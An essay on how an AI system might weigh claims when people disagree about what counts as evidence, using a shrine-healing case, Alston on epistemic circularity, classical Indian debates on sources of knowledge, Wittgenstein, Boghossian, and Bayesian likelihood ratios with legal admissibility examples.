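# How an AI should weigh claims when people disagree about what counts as evidence

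## What it means to disagree about the rules of evidence

People who disagree about a claim usually share a way of checking it. Two neighbours who disagree about the height of a tree can measure it. Other disagreements have no shared check, because the parties also differ over which sources can establish a fact, such as scientific measurement, other people's testimony, scripture, personal experience, or a community's memory. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, have mostly treated this as a problem between people or between communities. Chatbots built on large language models give the problem a new form, because a single system now answers people on every side of these disagreements and has to weigh their claims without a rule of evidence that they all accept.

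### A healing at a shrine

Doctors find that a woman has a tumour. Before her treatment starts, she prays at a shrine, and while praying she feels warmth pass through her and a sudden certainty that she will live. Six weeks later, a second scan shows that the tumour has shrunk by more than half. She asks an AI whether the prayer healed her.

A friend who shares her faith thinks the answer is plainly yes. He cites scripture, in which the sick recover after prayer, and he knows of other people who recovered after visiting the same shrine. Her oncologist thinks the answer is probably no. Some tumours shrink without treatment, which doctors call spontaneous remission. It is rare, but it happens whether or not people pray, and the oncologist can cite rates for it. The woman herself cites what she felt.

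The three of them could write out what happened and agree on all of it: the date of the visit, the words of the prayer, the warmth, both scans, the recoveries of other pilgrims, and the remissions of patients who never prayed. Nobody would have to accuse anybody of lying or misreading a scan. They would still disagree about her question, which is what caused what, because the list gives only the order of events. The friend sees a healing with several precedents, while the oncologist sees one unusual outcome among a great many patients, some of whom were bound to have prayed recently.

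The word "healed" adds a complication of its own. The friend may believe that God heals by way of ordinary biology, in which case he can accept everything the oncologist says about spontaneous remission and add that God brought this one about. Rates of remission then count against him much less than the oncologist might expect. They bear on the claim that tumours shrink more often when people pray, and he may never have made that claim. (Or he may mean exactly that. An adviser who doesn't find out will argue past him.)

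### The terms

An *epistemic principle* is a rule about which sources or methods can justify a belief. "Trust memory" is one, and nearly everyone follows it. A man who remembers locking his door believes he locked it, without first checking whether his memory is reliable. *Admissible evidence* is what a given person, tradition or institution allows to count for or against a claim. The phrase comes from law, where a judge may keep hearsay from the jury even though the jurors would have found it persuasive.

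Claims can rest on different sources. *Testimony* means believing something because someone said or wrote it, which is how people know their own date of birth. *Revelation* is knowledge that people believe comes from a divine or spiritual source, directly or through a text or prophet. Muslims believe that Muhammad received the Quran this way. *Personal experience* is what someone undergoes first-hand, such as the warmth at the shrine. *Empirical data* are observations that others can repeat using a stated method, such as the diameter of a tumour on a scan.

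In practice, these sources overlap more than talk of "faith" and "science" suggests. The oncologist knows the remissions behind those rates only from reading about them, and so relies on colleagues' testimony. The friend's other healings are a loose sort of data, a count of pilgrims who recovered without a count of those who didn't. When the woman describes her experience to the AI, it has only her testimony that she felt something, which is different evidence from the experience itself.

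Philosophers call a disagreement *deep* when it persists because the parties hold different epistemic principles, as well as different beliefs. The oncologist's principle for cures might be to credit a treatment only if patients who receive it recover more often than similar patients who do not. The friend's might be to trust what scripture teaches about prayer. Each can share every fact they have without changing the other's mind. Asking them to defend their principles does not help much either, since people tend to defend a source by relying on that same source, and this is true of memory and observation as well as scripture.

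### Three disputes that sound alike

But not every argument about the shrine is deep. The friend and the oncologist could be having any of three arguments, and may not know which.

They could be arguing over a fact, namely whether the tumour really shrank. The two scans may have cut through it at different angles, or the first may have picked up swelling unrelated to the tumour. Another scan or a biopsy would do much to settle the question, and both of them would accept the result.

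They could be arguing over how much weight the evidence deserves. Say the friend knows of nine pilgrims who recovered. The oncologist agrees that nine recoveries count for something but wants to know how many people came to the shrine and went home no better, since nine recoveries would be astonishing among ten pilgrims but not among a hundred thousand. Both accept the recoveries as evidence but disagree about how strong it is, a question that probability theory can make exact. More information about the pilgrims could bring their views closer together.

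Or they could be arguing over whether a source counts at all. The woman considers the warmth her most direct evidence. The oncologist thinks it is no evidence at all about what went on inside the tumour, so a more detailed description of it would make no difference. Yet the same oncologist takes her word when she reports pain, because no instrument measures pain better than the patient's own report. So people admit or exclude a source *for a particular question*, and it is probably an overstatement to say that an oncologist "rejects personal experience".

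A good deal of trouble comes from sentences that could belong to more than one of these arguments. A doctor or a chatbot might easily say "There is no evidence that prayer healed you", which could mean that nobody has studied cases like hers, that researchers have looked and found no effect, or that nothing she has offered is the kind of thing that counts. The first two readings are about the state of research, which she could in principle check. The third applies an epistemic principle that she may not hold, while sounding like a report of research. "Anecdotes aren't evidence" misleads in the opposite way, because it sounds like a rule about admissibility. Many people who say it would admit, if pressed, that an anecdote counts for a little, so the argument is about weight. Believers can make a similar mistake. If the oncologist wonders aloud whether the first scan was accurate, the friend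 may hear contempt for scripture when the oncologist only doubts the scan.

One rough test is to ask people what would change their minds. If the oncologist names a measurement, the argument is about a fact. If the answer is a better count of pilgrims, the argument is about how much weight the evidence deserves. If no report of that kind would change anyone's mind, however detailed or sincere, they disagree about admissibility. Real arguments often contain all three kinds of disagreement, so the test may need repeating for each piece of evidence.

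### Three decisions for the AI

To answer the woman's question, the AI has to decide how likely it is that the prayer healed her, what to tell her, and what to help her do. The probability alone doesn't determine what the AI should say or help with.

Saying that a language model "holds" a probability is a simplified way of describing the degree of confidence that would make sense of its answers and recommendations taken together. The model need not store a number for the claim anywhere. We can still ask whether that degree of confidence is reasonable, as we can with a doctor who has never put a number on their confidence.

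What an AI should assert is a separate question, as a public quarrel in the autumn of 2026 shows. Grok, a chatbot that competes with ChatGPT, affirmed that Jesus is the Son of God. Days later, according to Crossmap News' *Sam Altman warns against AI gaining religious authority* (2026), the chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, expressed strong discomfort with efforts to attribute religious or moral authority to AI systems. A devout Christian could believe Grok's statement and still share Altman's discomfort, because they might think a chatbot shouldn't be the one to make it. OpenAI's researchers similarly held that AI should not become "an arbiter of religious truth", in an October analysis quoted in The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026). Their position concerns what an AI should assert and leaves open what it should believe.

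When an AI helps someone act on a belief, it also matters how much harm would follow if the belief is wrong. Suppose the woman wants help writing a thank-you note to the keepers of the shrine. The AI can help whatever probability it gives to the healing, since little goes wrong if she is mistaken. If she wants help with an email cancelling her remaining scans, a mistake could do much more harm. Even a fairly small chance that the tumour will grow back could make cancelling a bad idea, so an adviser who thought the prayer had probably healed her could still see the danger.

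This last case also limits what an AI can stay silent about. It can decline to say whether God heals people, but it can't help her decide about the scans without at least an implicit view of how likely the tumour is to return. The question of what it should write back to her is harder, and the answer depends on all three decisions.

### How an AI differs from a human adviser

A pastor or a doctor has to make the same decisions, but the setting makes it clearer which standards of evidence apply. OpenAI's *How pastor Ben Palka uses ChatGPT to deepen human connections* (2026), a promotional profile, describes a church member who often brings the pastor an AI-generated answer and asks what he thinks of it. That member knows whose standards he is asking for. If the woman with the tumour took her question to this pastor, both of them would know from the start that scripture counted as evidence,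 whereas she and her oncologist would both know that it did not, at least for explaining a scan. Either adviser could also ask her what she meant, and keep asking over several weeks.

An AI has no such understanding with the people who write to it. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in early 2026, according to an OpenAI figure cited in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026). OpenAI describes its user base as becoming "more global and more diverse" in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

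A sizeable share of their questions are about religion. Between September 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI counted about 70 million requests on the subject each week. The Christian Post, which reviewed the analysis, reports that about 45% were on Islam, 34% on Christianity, 4% on Hinduism, 2% on Judaism and 1% on Buddhism. Some 22 million requests a week concerned the study of religious texts, and 16 million concerned practices and holidays. A similar number concerned beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance, which presumably includes questions like the woman's.

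These numbers count topics rather than believers. *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible*, from Christian Today, points out that some people may be asking about a faith that isn't theirs. But requests about Islam rose around Ramadan, and requests about Christianity rose around Easter, so many of the people asking were probably keeping the holiday. The five religions with published shares also account for only 86% of the total. Tejeda y Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI's Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, asks how OpenAI recognises and counts requests about minority faiths such as modern Paganism and Witchcraft. This is a fair question, and it bears on disagreements about evidence because whoever sorts the requests must first decide what a religious practice looks like.

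The question "Did the prayer at the shrine heal me?" might come from a Catholic, a Hindu, or a nursing student writing an essay, and often nothing in the message shows which. If the system guesses the person's tradition and answers accordingly, it may tell one woman that prayer healed her and another, with identical scans, that it did not. If it gives everyone the same answer, it applies one set of epistemic principles to many people who reject them. It could instead *answer within a framework*, which means reporting what follows inside a tradition without asserting that the tradition's sources are reliable. That avoids some of the difficulty, but the woman may have wanted to know whether the prayer actually healed her.

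The AI's own testimony is also unusual. The friend can say which pilgrims he met and the oncologist can name the journal, but a language model has no first-hand experience of pilgrims or tumours. It generates its answer from patterns in its training text, which includes medical papers, sermons, accounts of healings and sceptics' arguments, in proportions that nobody chose with her question in mind. Some systems can look up and cite sources, which helps, but which sources they choose and how they describe them still depend on training.

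For some traditions, the source of a claim matters a great deal. Yaqub Chaudhary, a visiting scholar at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, doubts that a model can deliver religious information that is valid and attributable. His own faith, Islam, regards the Quran as the direct and unaltered word of God. In an article on the website Brewminate, he asks whether an answer truly communicates Islamic meaning if a model produced it by mixing together whatever its training set contained. He is especially concerned with rulings on what Islam permits, recommends or forbids. A believer who needs to know *whose* ruling it is has a reason to disregard the model's answer even when the wording is right, though one could reply that a correct ruling is correct wherever it comes from. This is another dispute about admissibility, with the AI as the disputed source.

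An AI model also repeats its errors across many conversations. An oncologist who dismisses what patients felt at a shrine affects the patients of one clinic, and a nearby priest may well err the other way. Errors like these partly cancel out among many independent advisers. They don't cancel when one model does the advising, because every conversation draws on the same training, and a woman who opens a new chat to get a second opinion is asking the same adviser again. A slant in the answers to 1% of the weekly requests about beliefs, meaning and guidance would affect roughly 160,000 answers a week, all in the same direction. Some slants may be far more common. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports research in which people judged religion relevant to answers about grief and loss 59% of the time, while AI models mentioned it 16% of the time.

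## Why no source of knowledge can prove its own reliability

If someone asks the friend from the shrine why he trusts scripture about healing, he might answer that it is the word of God and, if asked how he knows that, quote a verse. The oncologist will probably see right away that this reasoning is circular. But the oncologist trusts observation and has much the same difficulty explaining why. The natural answer is that observation has served doctors well so far, and the oncologist knows this from observation.

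Philosophers call it *epistemic circularity* when someone defends a source's reliability by using that same source. If every source has this problem, calling the friend's argument circular is a weaker objection than it sounds.

### The goldfinch at the window

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The simplest way is to compile a track record. You look out of the window and form the belief that there is a goldfinch outside, and someone checks whether there is one. After many such checks, it might turn out that 97% of your beliefs were true. But the checker also had to look out of the window, so the track record relies on sense perception to show that sense perception is reliable.

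Alston considers several ways to avoid this problem. A camera could record the garden, but somebody has to look at the photographs, and if a machine reads them, somebody has to read its output. He also imagines a science of ecology advanced enough to calculate that a goldfinch is at the window, as astronomers calculated Neptune's position before they found it. But ecologists would still have built that science from observations, and they would need observed facts about this garden to apply it.

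A more ambitious defence is that perception works. People who rely on it can predict and control events, and they mostly agree about what is in front of them. This would be very odd if their senses were usually wrong. It is a good argument, but it has the same flaw, because we use our senses to check that a prediction came true and to learn that other people agree with us.

The general argument goes like this:

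1. To show that a source is reliable, you need a record of cases in which it gave the right answer.
2. To compile the record, you need some way of finding out what the right answer was.
3. If you use the source you are testing, you have argued in a circle.
4. If you use a different source, someone can ask how you know that *that* one is reliable, and you are back at step 1.

You can then return to a source you have already used, keep citing new sources forever, or stop at a source you trust without argument. Alston thinks we can mostly ignore the second option, because people have only a few kinds of source. Someone who defends memory by citing diaries, and diaries by citing eyesight, will soon run out of new kinds to cite.

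He calls a source *basic* if any otherwise good argument for its reliability must use premises from that source. He finds it plausible that perception, memory and reasoning are all basic, but leaves open that a clever argument from pure reason might show that perception is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* goes further and concludes that we cannot have noncircular reasons for trusting the sources we rely on.

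Alston's paper doesn't discuss scripture, but its four steps apply to it unchanged. (He later built a defence of religious experience on the parallel with perception.) Scripture differs from perception in two ways that matter here. First, it may well not be a basic source. Archaeologists can check some of what it reports about kings and cities by digging, which lets critics test it and believers defend it. Second, the friend needs eyesight to read scripture, but the oncologist doesn't need scripture to read a scan, so both already rely on perception and only the friend relies on scripture. These differences don't show that scripture is unreliable, but they make perception the more useful starting point when the two argue.

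### How much damage the circle does

Some circular arguments are plainly worthless. Barnett discusses an example that he traces to Jonathan Vogel, about a driver called Roxanne. Her fuel gauge works, but she has no reason to think so, and no other way of knowing how much fuel she has. Suppose she looks at the gauge, which reads half full. She concludes that the tank is half full, and therefore that the gauge got it right. She does this every day for a month and ends up with a perfect record. She has learned nothing about the gauge, since a broken one would have scored just as well. (Asking a chatbot whether its own answers are reliable, and believing it, is not much better.)

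Alston nevertheless thinks that a circular argument for the reliability of perception can justify its conclusion. He points out that the premises of the track-record argument are about goldfinches and trees, so the argument doesn't use its conclusion, that perception is reliable, as a premise. Anyone who gives the argument does take the reliability of perception for granted *in practice*, by believing their eyes. Alston asks whether they must first have justified that assumption.

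Alston thinks that if you seem to see a tree, and have no particular reason to distrust your eyes, you are justified in believing that there is a tree. On his view, you don't also need a justified theory about eyesight, which most people have never had. If you did, the same reasoning would require a further theory, that people with both the experience and the theory are usually right, and then another one about that. At some point, being in a certain condition has to be enough to justify a belief, and Alston sees no reason why having the experience shouldn't be enough.

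So the premises can be justified before anyone asks about reliability, and the argument can succeed. But this seems to help Roxanne as well. It might help the friend too, if a believer with no special reason for doubt is justified in believing what he reads in scripture. Alston shows only that if a source gives us justified beliefs, the circularity doesn't stop us from using them to justify trusting the source. The friend and the oncologist disagree about which sources meet that condition.

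Alston concedes that a circular argument can't rationally persuade anyone who doesn't already rely on the source. The oncologist's case for observation convinces nearly everyone only because nearly everyone already trusted observation.

Barnett is stricter. He holds that it is illegitimate to appeal to a questionable source on any matter, including its own reliability. On this view, Roxanne goes wrong earlier than she seems to, when she first believes that the tank is half full. That seems right about the gauge, but between people a lot depends on what makes a source "questionable". Presumably the doubt needs a reason behind it, since otherwise a man who distrusts doctors could disqualify every scan just by saying so.

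According to Alston, we do lose the hope of justifying everything at once. He defines a very demanding standard, which requires you to justify a belief by argument, then justify every premise of that argument by argument, and so on until no question is left. No belief can meet it. He compares our position to tying things down with rope. We can tie down any belief as firmly as we like, but we can't also tie down every rope we use. Like him, I think this undermines philosophers' ambitions more than it undermines knowledge.

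### The Indian debate

Perhaps the oldest full treatment of the problem comes from India, where philosophers writing in Sanskrit argued about *pramāṇas*, or sources of knowledge, for almost twenty centuries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology in Classical Indian Philosophy* describes how the main schools listed different sources. The lists mattered partly because some schools accepted the authority of the Veda, a body of ancient scripture, and others denied it.

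| School | Sources it admits | View of the Veda |
|---|---|---|
| Cārvāka (materialists) | Perception | No authority, since testimony is not a source |
| Buddhist logicians | Perception, inference | No authority; Buddhist teaching rests on reasoning and experience |
| Nyāya | Perception, inference, analogy, testimony | True testimony, which most Nyāya philosophers attribute to God |
| Bhāṭṭa Mīmāṃsā | Those four, plus presumption and non-perception | True, and without an author who could have made a mistake |

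Some of these differences are less substantial than they look. The standard example of *presumption* is that Devadatta is fat but never eats during the day, so he must eat at night. *Non-perception* is how you know that your glasses are not on the table. Nyāya philosophers accept both conclusions but classify them under inference or perception.

Cārvāka philosophers rejected testimony as a source of knowledge because a listener has to assume that the speaker is telling the truth. They rejected inference on similar grounds, since a rule like "where there's smoke, there's fire" covers far more cases than anyone has perceived. Their opponents replied that Cārvākas also rely on generalisations whenever they speak, because they expect words to mean what they meant yesterday. Buddhists accepted that we learn from other people, but treated it as a kind of inference, in which we conclude that a claim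 is probably true because a trustworthy speaker made it. Nyāya philosophers thought this confused learning from a speaker with checking whether she is reliable. They held that we normally learn just from being told, and check the speaker when something makes us doubt her.

Arguing about sources of knowledge rather than texts also had a practical advantage for Buddhists, because it let them set aside some bitter disputes about which of their own scriptures were authentic (Hayes 1998, *Buddhist philosophy, Indian*).

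The deepest challenge to all the lists came from the Buddhist philosopher Nāgārjuna, who lived around 150–250 CE. If we establish objects by means of the sources, he asked, how do we establish the sources? Sharma, in *Nagarjuna's Vigrahavyavartani*, lays out the four answers that Nāgārjuna considered:

- **One source establishes another.** This starts an infinite regress.
- **The objects establish the source.** But we were supposed to need the source in order to know about the objects.
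- **Source and object establish each other.** This is a circle.
- **The source establishes itself.** Defenders of this answer compared a source to a fire, which lights up itself along with the room.

Nāgārjuna denied that fire lights itself up, since it was never in the dark. He also asked why sources of knowledge should be exempt from a demand that his opponents made of everything else. Sharma partly defends the comparison with fire. An experience may well reveal that it is happening, as a light reveals that it is on, but we have to act on the experience and see how things turn out to learn whether it is accurate. The woman at the shrine can be certain that she felt warmth without being certain what caused it.

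Jan Westerhoff's article on Nāgārjuna in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates why a source of knowledge can't establish its own reliability. If someone hands you a pile of elaborate gadgets and asks you to pick out the five best tin openers, you can't do it by studying the gadgets, however closely, until you try them on a tin. Similarly, we can't use an inner feature of a source, such as the feeling of certainty that comes with it, to show that the source gets things right unless we first find out whether that feature goes along with being right.

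The Nyāya reply appears in the school's founding text, the *Nyāya-sūtra*, and relies on a comparison with a scale. A merchant uses a scale to weigh gold. He can also test the scale, by putting a piece of gold of known weight on it. So the same thing can be a means of measuring at one time and an object of measurement at another, and there is nothing paradoxical about that. (Scholars once took Nyāya to be the target of Nāgārjuna's attack. Kania (2024) reports that Eli Franco has recently argued otherwise, so this may not have been a direct exchange.)

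The reply is incomplete, because the merchant also has to know the weight of the test piece, and presumably someone weighed that on another scale. Vātsyāyana, who wrote the oldest surviving commentary on the *Nyāya-sūtra* in the fourth century, answers that we don't have to keep checking forever. People sometimes check a claim without checking what they checked it with. If they had to check everything first, nobody would ever act, and people plainly do. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on Indian epistemology sums up the Nyāya principle as "Innocent until reasonably challenged".

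This is very close to what Alston argued about sixteen centuries later. It also shows that trusting sources by default isn't enough alone to favour science over scripture, because Nyāya philosophers extended the same trust to testimony and accepted the Veda. Nāgārjuna may not have been a total sceptic. On Westerhoff's reading, he denied only that anything is a source of knowledge *by its own nature*. We use our beliefs about objects to test our methods, and use the methods to correct our beliefs, until the two fit together.

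### Propositions that stay fixed

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that some beliefs are not candidates for proof. *On Certainty*, published in 1969 from notes he wrote in the last two years of his life, considers propositions such as "I have two hands" and "the earth existed long before I was born". Nobody normally argues for these, and it's hard to see how anyone could, because any evidence would be less certain than the proposition itself. He compared them to the hinges of a door, which have to stay put if the door is to turn, because we couldn't investigate anything if we doubted everything at once. The oncologist who wonders whether the first scan was accurate does not also wonder whether the patient had a body.

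Alston thinks we can be justified in trusting our eyes, while Wittgenstein suggests that asking for a justification is sometimes a mistake. His view explains well how inquiry works, but it's less clear that it gives anyone a reason to think their hinges are true. He discusses people who consult an oracle where we would consult a physicist, and asks whether we can call them wrong without using our own way of judging to attack theirs. Hinges can also change. Wittgenstein treated it as settled that nobody had been to the moon or could get there, but astronauts landed on it the year his book came out.

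In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985), Robert Fogelin argued that some disagreements have no rational resolution. Ordinary arguments work, he thought, because the people having them share many beliefs and ways of settling questions. In a deep disagreement, people's framework beliefs themselves clash, so they lack the common ground that argument needs. One of his examples was abortion. Two people can agree about all the biology and reason without mistakes, but still disagree because one of them believes that a soul is present from conception. In such cases, Fogelin thought, people can only try persuasion of the sort that Wittgenstein associated with missionaries.

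Philosophers have objected to this in several ways. Andrew Lugg replied in 1986 that people often reach shared ground by arguing, rather than needing it before they start. Richard Feldman argued in 2005 that if neither side can show that it is right, it would be perfectly rational for both to resolve the disagreement by suspending judgement. That doesn't help a woman who has to decide whether to keep her hospital appointment. It is also unclear how anyone could tell a deep disagreement from a very long one, since people do sometimes change their minds about souls.

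I think Fogelin is right that two people can reach points where they have no reasons left to offer each other, but few disputes consist entirely of such points. The friend and the oncologist still have a lot to work with, since they both rely on memory and arithmetic, speak the same language, and care whether the woman recovers.

### Galileo and Bellarmine

If neither side can prove its standards without using them, perhaps there is no fact about whose standards are right. The usual example of this view, called *epistemic relativism*, is Galileo's dispute with Cardinal Robert Bellarmine over whether the earth moves. Galileo relied on what he saw through a telescope, while Bellarmine relied on scripture, which he and the Church Fathers understood to say that the sun moves round the earth. In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), the philosopher Richard Rorty argued that nothing available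 at the time could have shown Bellarmine's appeal to scripture to be unscientific, and that our idea of what counts as scientific is partly a result of Galileo's victory.

Paul Boghossian's *Fear of Knowledge* (2006) is the best-known attack on this view. He describes relativists as holding that evidence justifies a belief only according to some system of standards, and that no system is more correct than any other.

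One of his replies is that Bellarmine's standards weren't so different from Galileo's. Bellarmine used his eyes to find out whether it was raining, and to read the Bible. If he thought he had ordinary historical evidence that the Bible was the word of God, he and Galileo shared their basic standards and disagreed about what followed from them. If he trusted his eyes about everything except the heavens, and had no reason for the exception, his standards look arbitrary.

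The history mostly supports this. In 1611 Bellarmine asked the Jesuit mathematicians in Rome whether Galileo's reported observations were real, and they largely confirmed them. In a letter of 1615 he wrote that if someone truly demonstrated that the earth goes round the sun, theologians would have to be very careful in explaining the passages of scripture that seem to say otherwise. He doubted that such a demonstration existed, and he had some reason to. Galileo had seen that Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the moon, which ruled out Ptolemy's system but not Tycho Brahe's, in which the planets circle the sun while the sun circles the earth. So a good part of the dispute was about how strong the evidence had to be to overturn the usual reading of scripture.

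Boghossian also argues that relativism undermines itself. Suppose Galileo becomes a relativist. He used to think that his observations justified his belief about Venus. Now he thinks only that they justify it according to his system, and Bellarmine could agree with that, since it only describes the system. And if Galileo believes that no standard is really correct, it's hard to see why he should keep using his own. A relativist can reply that standards are less like claims than like the rules of chess, which nobody expects to be true. But people choose to play chess, while the woman with the tumour wants to know what is going on in her body, and she can't learn that from being told that the answer depends on which rules she uses.

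Finally, Boghossian answers the argument from circularity much as Alston and Vātsyāyana do. He holds that we are entitled to use our own standards without first proving them, until we have a proper reason to doubt them. We might have such a reason if we met people whose standards really were different and whose achievements were impressive enough to make us doubt our own standards, but not if we merely imagined somebody with different standards.

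I think these replies show that "nobody's standards are better" doesn't follow from "nobody can prove their standards". But they don't establish whose standards are better, since Bellarmine could have accepted all of them.

### Comparing sources that cannot prove themselves

Neither a telescope nor a crystal ball can prove its own reliability, but a telescope is still the better tool for navigation. People can compare sources without first finding a non-circular proof that any of them is reliable. Three of these comparisons are especially useful, though people dispute each of them.

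You can check a source's internal consistency without trusting any rival source. If it gives contradictory answers, at least one of them is wrong. Indian philosophers developed this check into a method called *tarka*, for cases where both sides seemed to have good evidence. You assume your opponent's view is true and show that it leads to a consequence he can't accept. The schools agreed that this doesn't produce knowledge on its own, but that it can help decide between the two sides.

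An unreliable source can pass a test for contradictions, since, as Westerhoff points out, there are coherent fairy tales. A reliable source can also seem to fail it. A straight stick looks bent in water but feels straight, and sensible people look for an explanation rather than give up on their senses. Readers of scripture do the same. Early critics complained that the Veda seemed to prescribe ritual offerings at certain times of day and then to condemn them. Nyāya philosophers answered that the condemnation applies only to someone who commits to one time and then switches. It is hard to tell by looking for contradictions alone whether that answer is a discovery about the text or an excuse for it.

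When two sources prone to different errors give the same answer, it's unlikely to be a coincidence. A scan and a biopsy that both find a tumour are much better evidence than the same scan read twice. Agreement is weaker evidence when the sources aren't independent, so ten pilgrims who have told each other their stories may count for little more than one.

People also disagree about which other sources the test should include. To test a belief by whether it fits with others, we have to hold some of the others fixed, and Westerhoff notes that agreement with them means very little if they are inaccurate. A believer might also say that revelation concerns matters that no other source can reach. If so, the other sources neither contradict nor support revelation on those matters, so the test gives no reason to trust it there, though it might on others.

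**Opponents can check predictions.** In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's physics to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that spot. Someone who thought Newton's physics was nonsense could have looked through the same telescope. They would have had to trust their eyes, whose reliability they couldn't prove without circularity, but they already trusted them. I think successful prediction is the most useful of the three tests when people disagree about sources, because the doubter has to accept much less than the other side does.

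One problem with testing a theory by its predictions is that they can be right even when the theory is wrong. Astronomers used Ptolemy's system for centuries to predict the positions of the planets, with decent results.

Another is that people can explain failures away. Critics of the Veda pointed to rituals that were supposed to bring a couple a son, and didn't. The *Nyāya-sūtra* blames such failures on a fault in the ritual, the people performing it or the materials. This kind of explanation can be reasonable. Chemists may blame a failed reaction on dirty glassware, but they can inspect the glassware. If the only sign that a ritual went wrong is that no son arrived, the prediction could never have failed, and its successes are very weak evidence.

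The hardest problem is judging how far a good record extends. Nyāya philosophers defended the Veda by comparing it to medical texts. They argued that we can see the remedies work, which gives us reason to trust whoever wrote them, and that the Veda deserves trust on the same basis, even on matters we can't check. But being right about one subject is often poor evidence of being right about a very different one. This applies to the oncologist too. Medicine has an excellent record of predicting what tumours do, and an AI should rely on it heavily when the woman asks whether she still needs her scans. That record is much weaker evidence about whether God was at work in an ordinary remission, because no scan has ever tested a prediction about that.

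## How a dispute about admissibility becomes a question of weight

The oncologist refuses to count the warmth that the woman felt at the shrine as evidence about her tumour. Her friend thinks it obviously counts. If they argue about whether to admit it, they will soon be back to defending their sources, which neither can do without circular reasoning. They could instead ask how much more often people would feel such warmth if prayer had healed them than if it hadn't. The oncologist would answer "no more often", but they can now discuss what would make a nearby answer, such as "slightly more often", right.

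### Odds and likelihood ratios

*Bayes' rule*, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence in a claim. It is simplest with odds, which compare the probability that the claim is true with the probability that it is false. A 5% chance means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. In this form the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

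The prior odds are the odds of the claim before you consider the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Piero Avitabile and Gustavo Cevolani work through an example in *Logical Reasoning in Social Settings*, a volume edited by Piazza, Tesi and Vigiani (2025). Ann thinks there is a 5% chance that she has COVID-19. She takes a test that comes out positive for 70% of infected people and 10% of uninfected people, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 7. If she tests positive, her odds of being infected rise from 1:19 to 7:19, or a probability of about 27%. She would probably still be well, even though the result is good evidence that she is ill.

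Their second example is more extreme. Someone shoots a supporter at a football match with a crowd of 10,000, and the police stop a man they have no more reason to suspect than anyone else there. An expert reports that his fingerprints match those on the gun, with a likelihood ratio of 925. The chance that he is guilty is still only about 8%. Very strong evidence can leave a claim improbable, which people easily forget when they argue about whether something "is evidence".

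### Exclusion as a ratio of 1

A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged. Ignoring a piece of evidence also leaves the odds unchanged, so anyone who calls the warmth inadmissible is reasoning as if people healed by prayer feel it exactly as often as people whose tumours shrank for some other reason.

That is a surprisingly precise claim about the world. Someone who sees even a small chance that such feelings go along with healing, and no chance that they go along with its absence, should use a ratio slightly above 1. This concedes less to the friend than he might hope, because a ratio of 1.01 wouldn't change anyone's mind, and the oncologist could accept it without changing any treatment.

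The ratio also depends on which explanations you compare. The legal scholar Ronald Allen gives the example of a man who drove to a town on the day of a murder. The prosecution says he went there to kill someone, and the defence says he went to visit his mother. Both stories include the drive, so evidence of it can't help a jury choose between them, but it would count heavily against a third story in which he stayed at home.

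The British case of Sally Clark shows how badly people can misjudge the weight of evidence. Her two baby sons died in similar circumstances in 1996 and 1998. At her trial for murder, a paediatrician testified that the chance of two such natural deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. The jury convicted her, and an appeal court later reversed the conviction. One error was to treat the two deaths as independent, when a family's genes or surroundings might have made both more likely. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) points out that the figure would not settle the case even if it were right. Both babies would have died on either account, so the deaths alone have a likelihood ratio of 1 and don't favour murder over natural causes. To judge between the two, you also need to know how rarely mothers kill two of their babies.

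The same goes for the tumour, which would have shrunk whether prayer healed it or it went into spontaneous remission. The rarity of spontaneous remission supports the friend's explanation only if healing by prayer is less rare. The second scan has a likelihood ratio of about 1 between the two explanations, although neither the friend nor the oncologist would exclude it as evidence. The warmth is different because it might be more common under one explanation than the other.

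### Why courts exclude relevant evidence

Lawyers use "inadmissible" differently, for evidence that a judge keeps from the jury. In 1977 Richard Lempert proposed that evidence is relevant whenever its likelihood ratio differs from 1. If the murderer left type A blood and half of all possible suspects have that type, a suspect's type A blood has a ratio of 2. If only a quarter have it, the ratio is 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* describes how judges exclude a good deal of evidence even though it is relevant. They also admit evidence that turns out to be worthless. For example, a law-course handout, *Relevance, Probative Value, and Preponderance of the Evidence*, explains that jurors may give an eyewitness's testimony no weight if they think the witness is lying.

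Courts can exclude relevant evidence because it may prejudice the jury. In *Michelson v. United States* (1948), which *A New Baseline for Character Evidence* (2023) quotes, the US Supreme Court said that courts keep out evidence of bad character because it is "said to weigh too much with the jury", not because it is irrelevant. Under the federal rule that Justia's *Rule 403* reproduces, a judge may also exclude relevant evidence if the danger of prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value.

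Courts also consider how their rules will affect people's behaviour, a point Leubsdorf develops in *Evidence Law as a System of Incentives*. If lawyers could rely on hearsay, they would have less reason to find the person who saw what happened. Some exclusions also protect the other side from a risk it can't control, since it can't cross-examine an absent witness.

Does an AI ever have reasons like these? The argument from prejudice fits it awkwardly. A judge can send the jury out of the room, but a model that has read a moving story in a user's message has already read it. It is closer to a judge who sits without a jury, hears the evidence in order to rule on it, and then has to pretend not to know it. (Engineers could separate the roles, by having one system screen what another one reads.)

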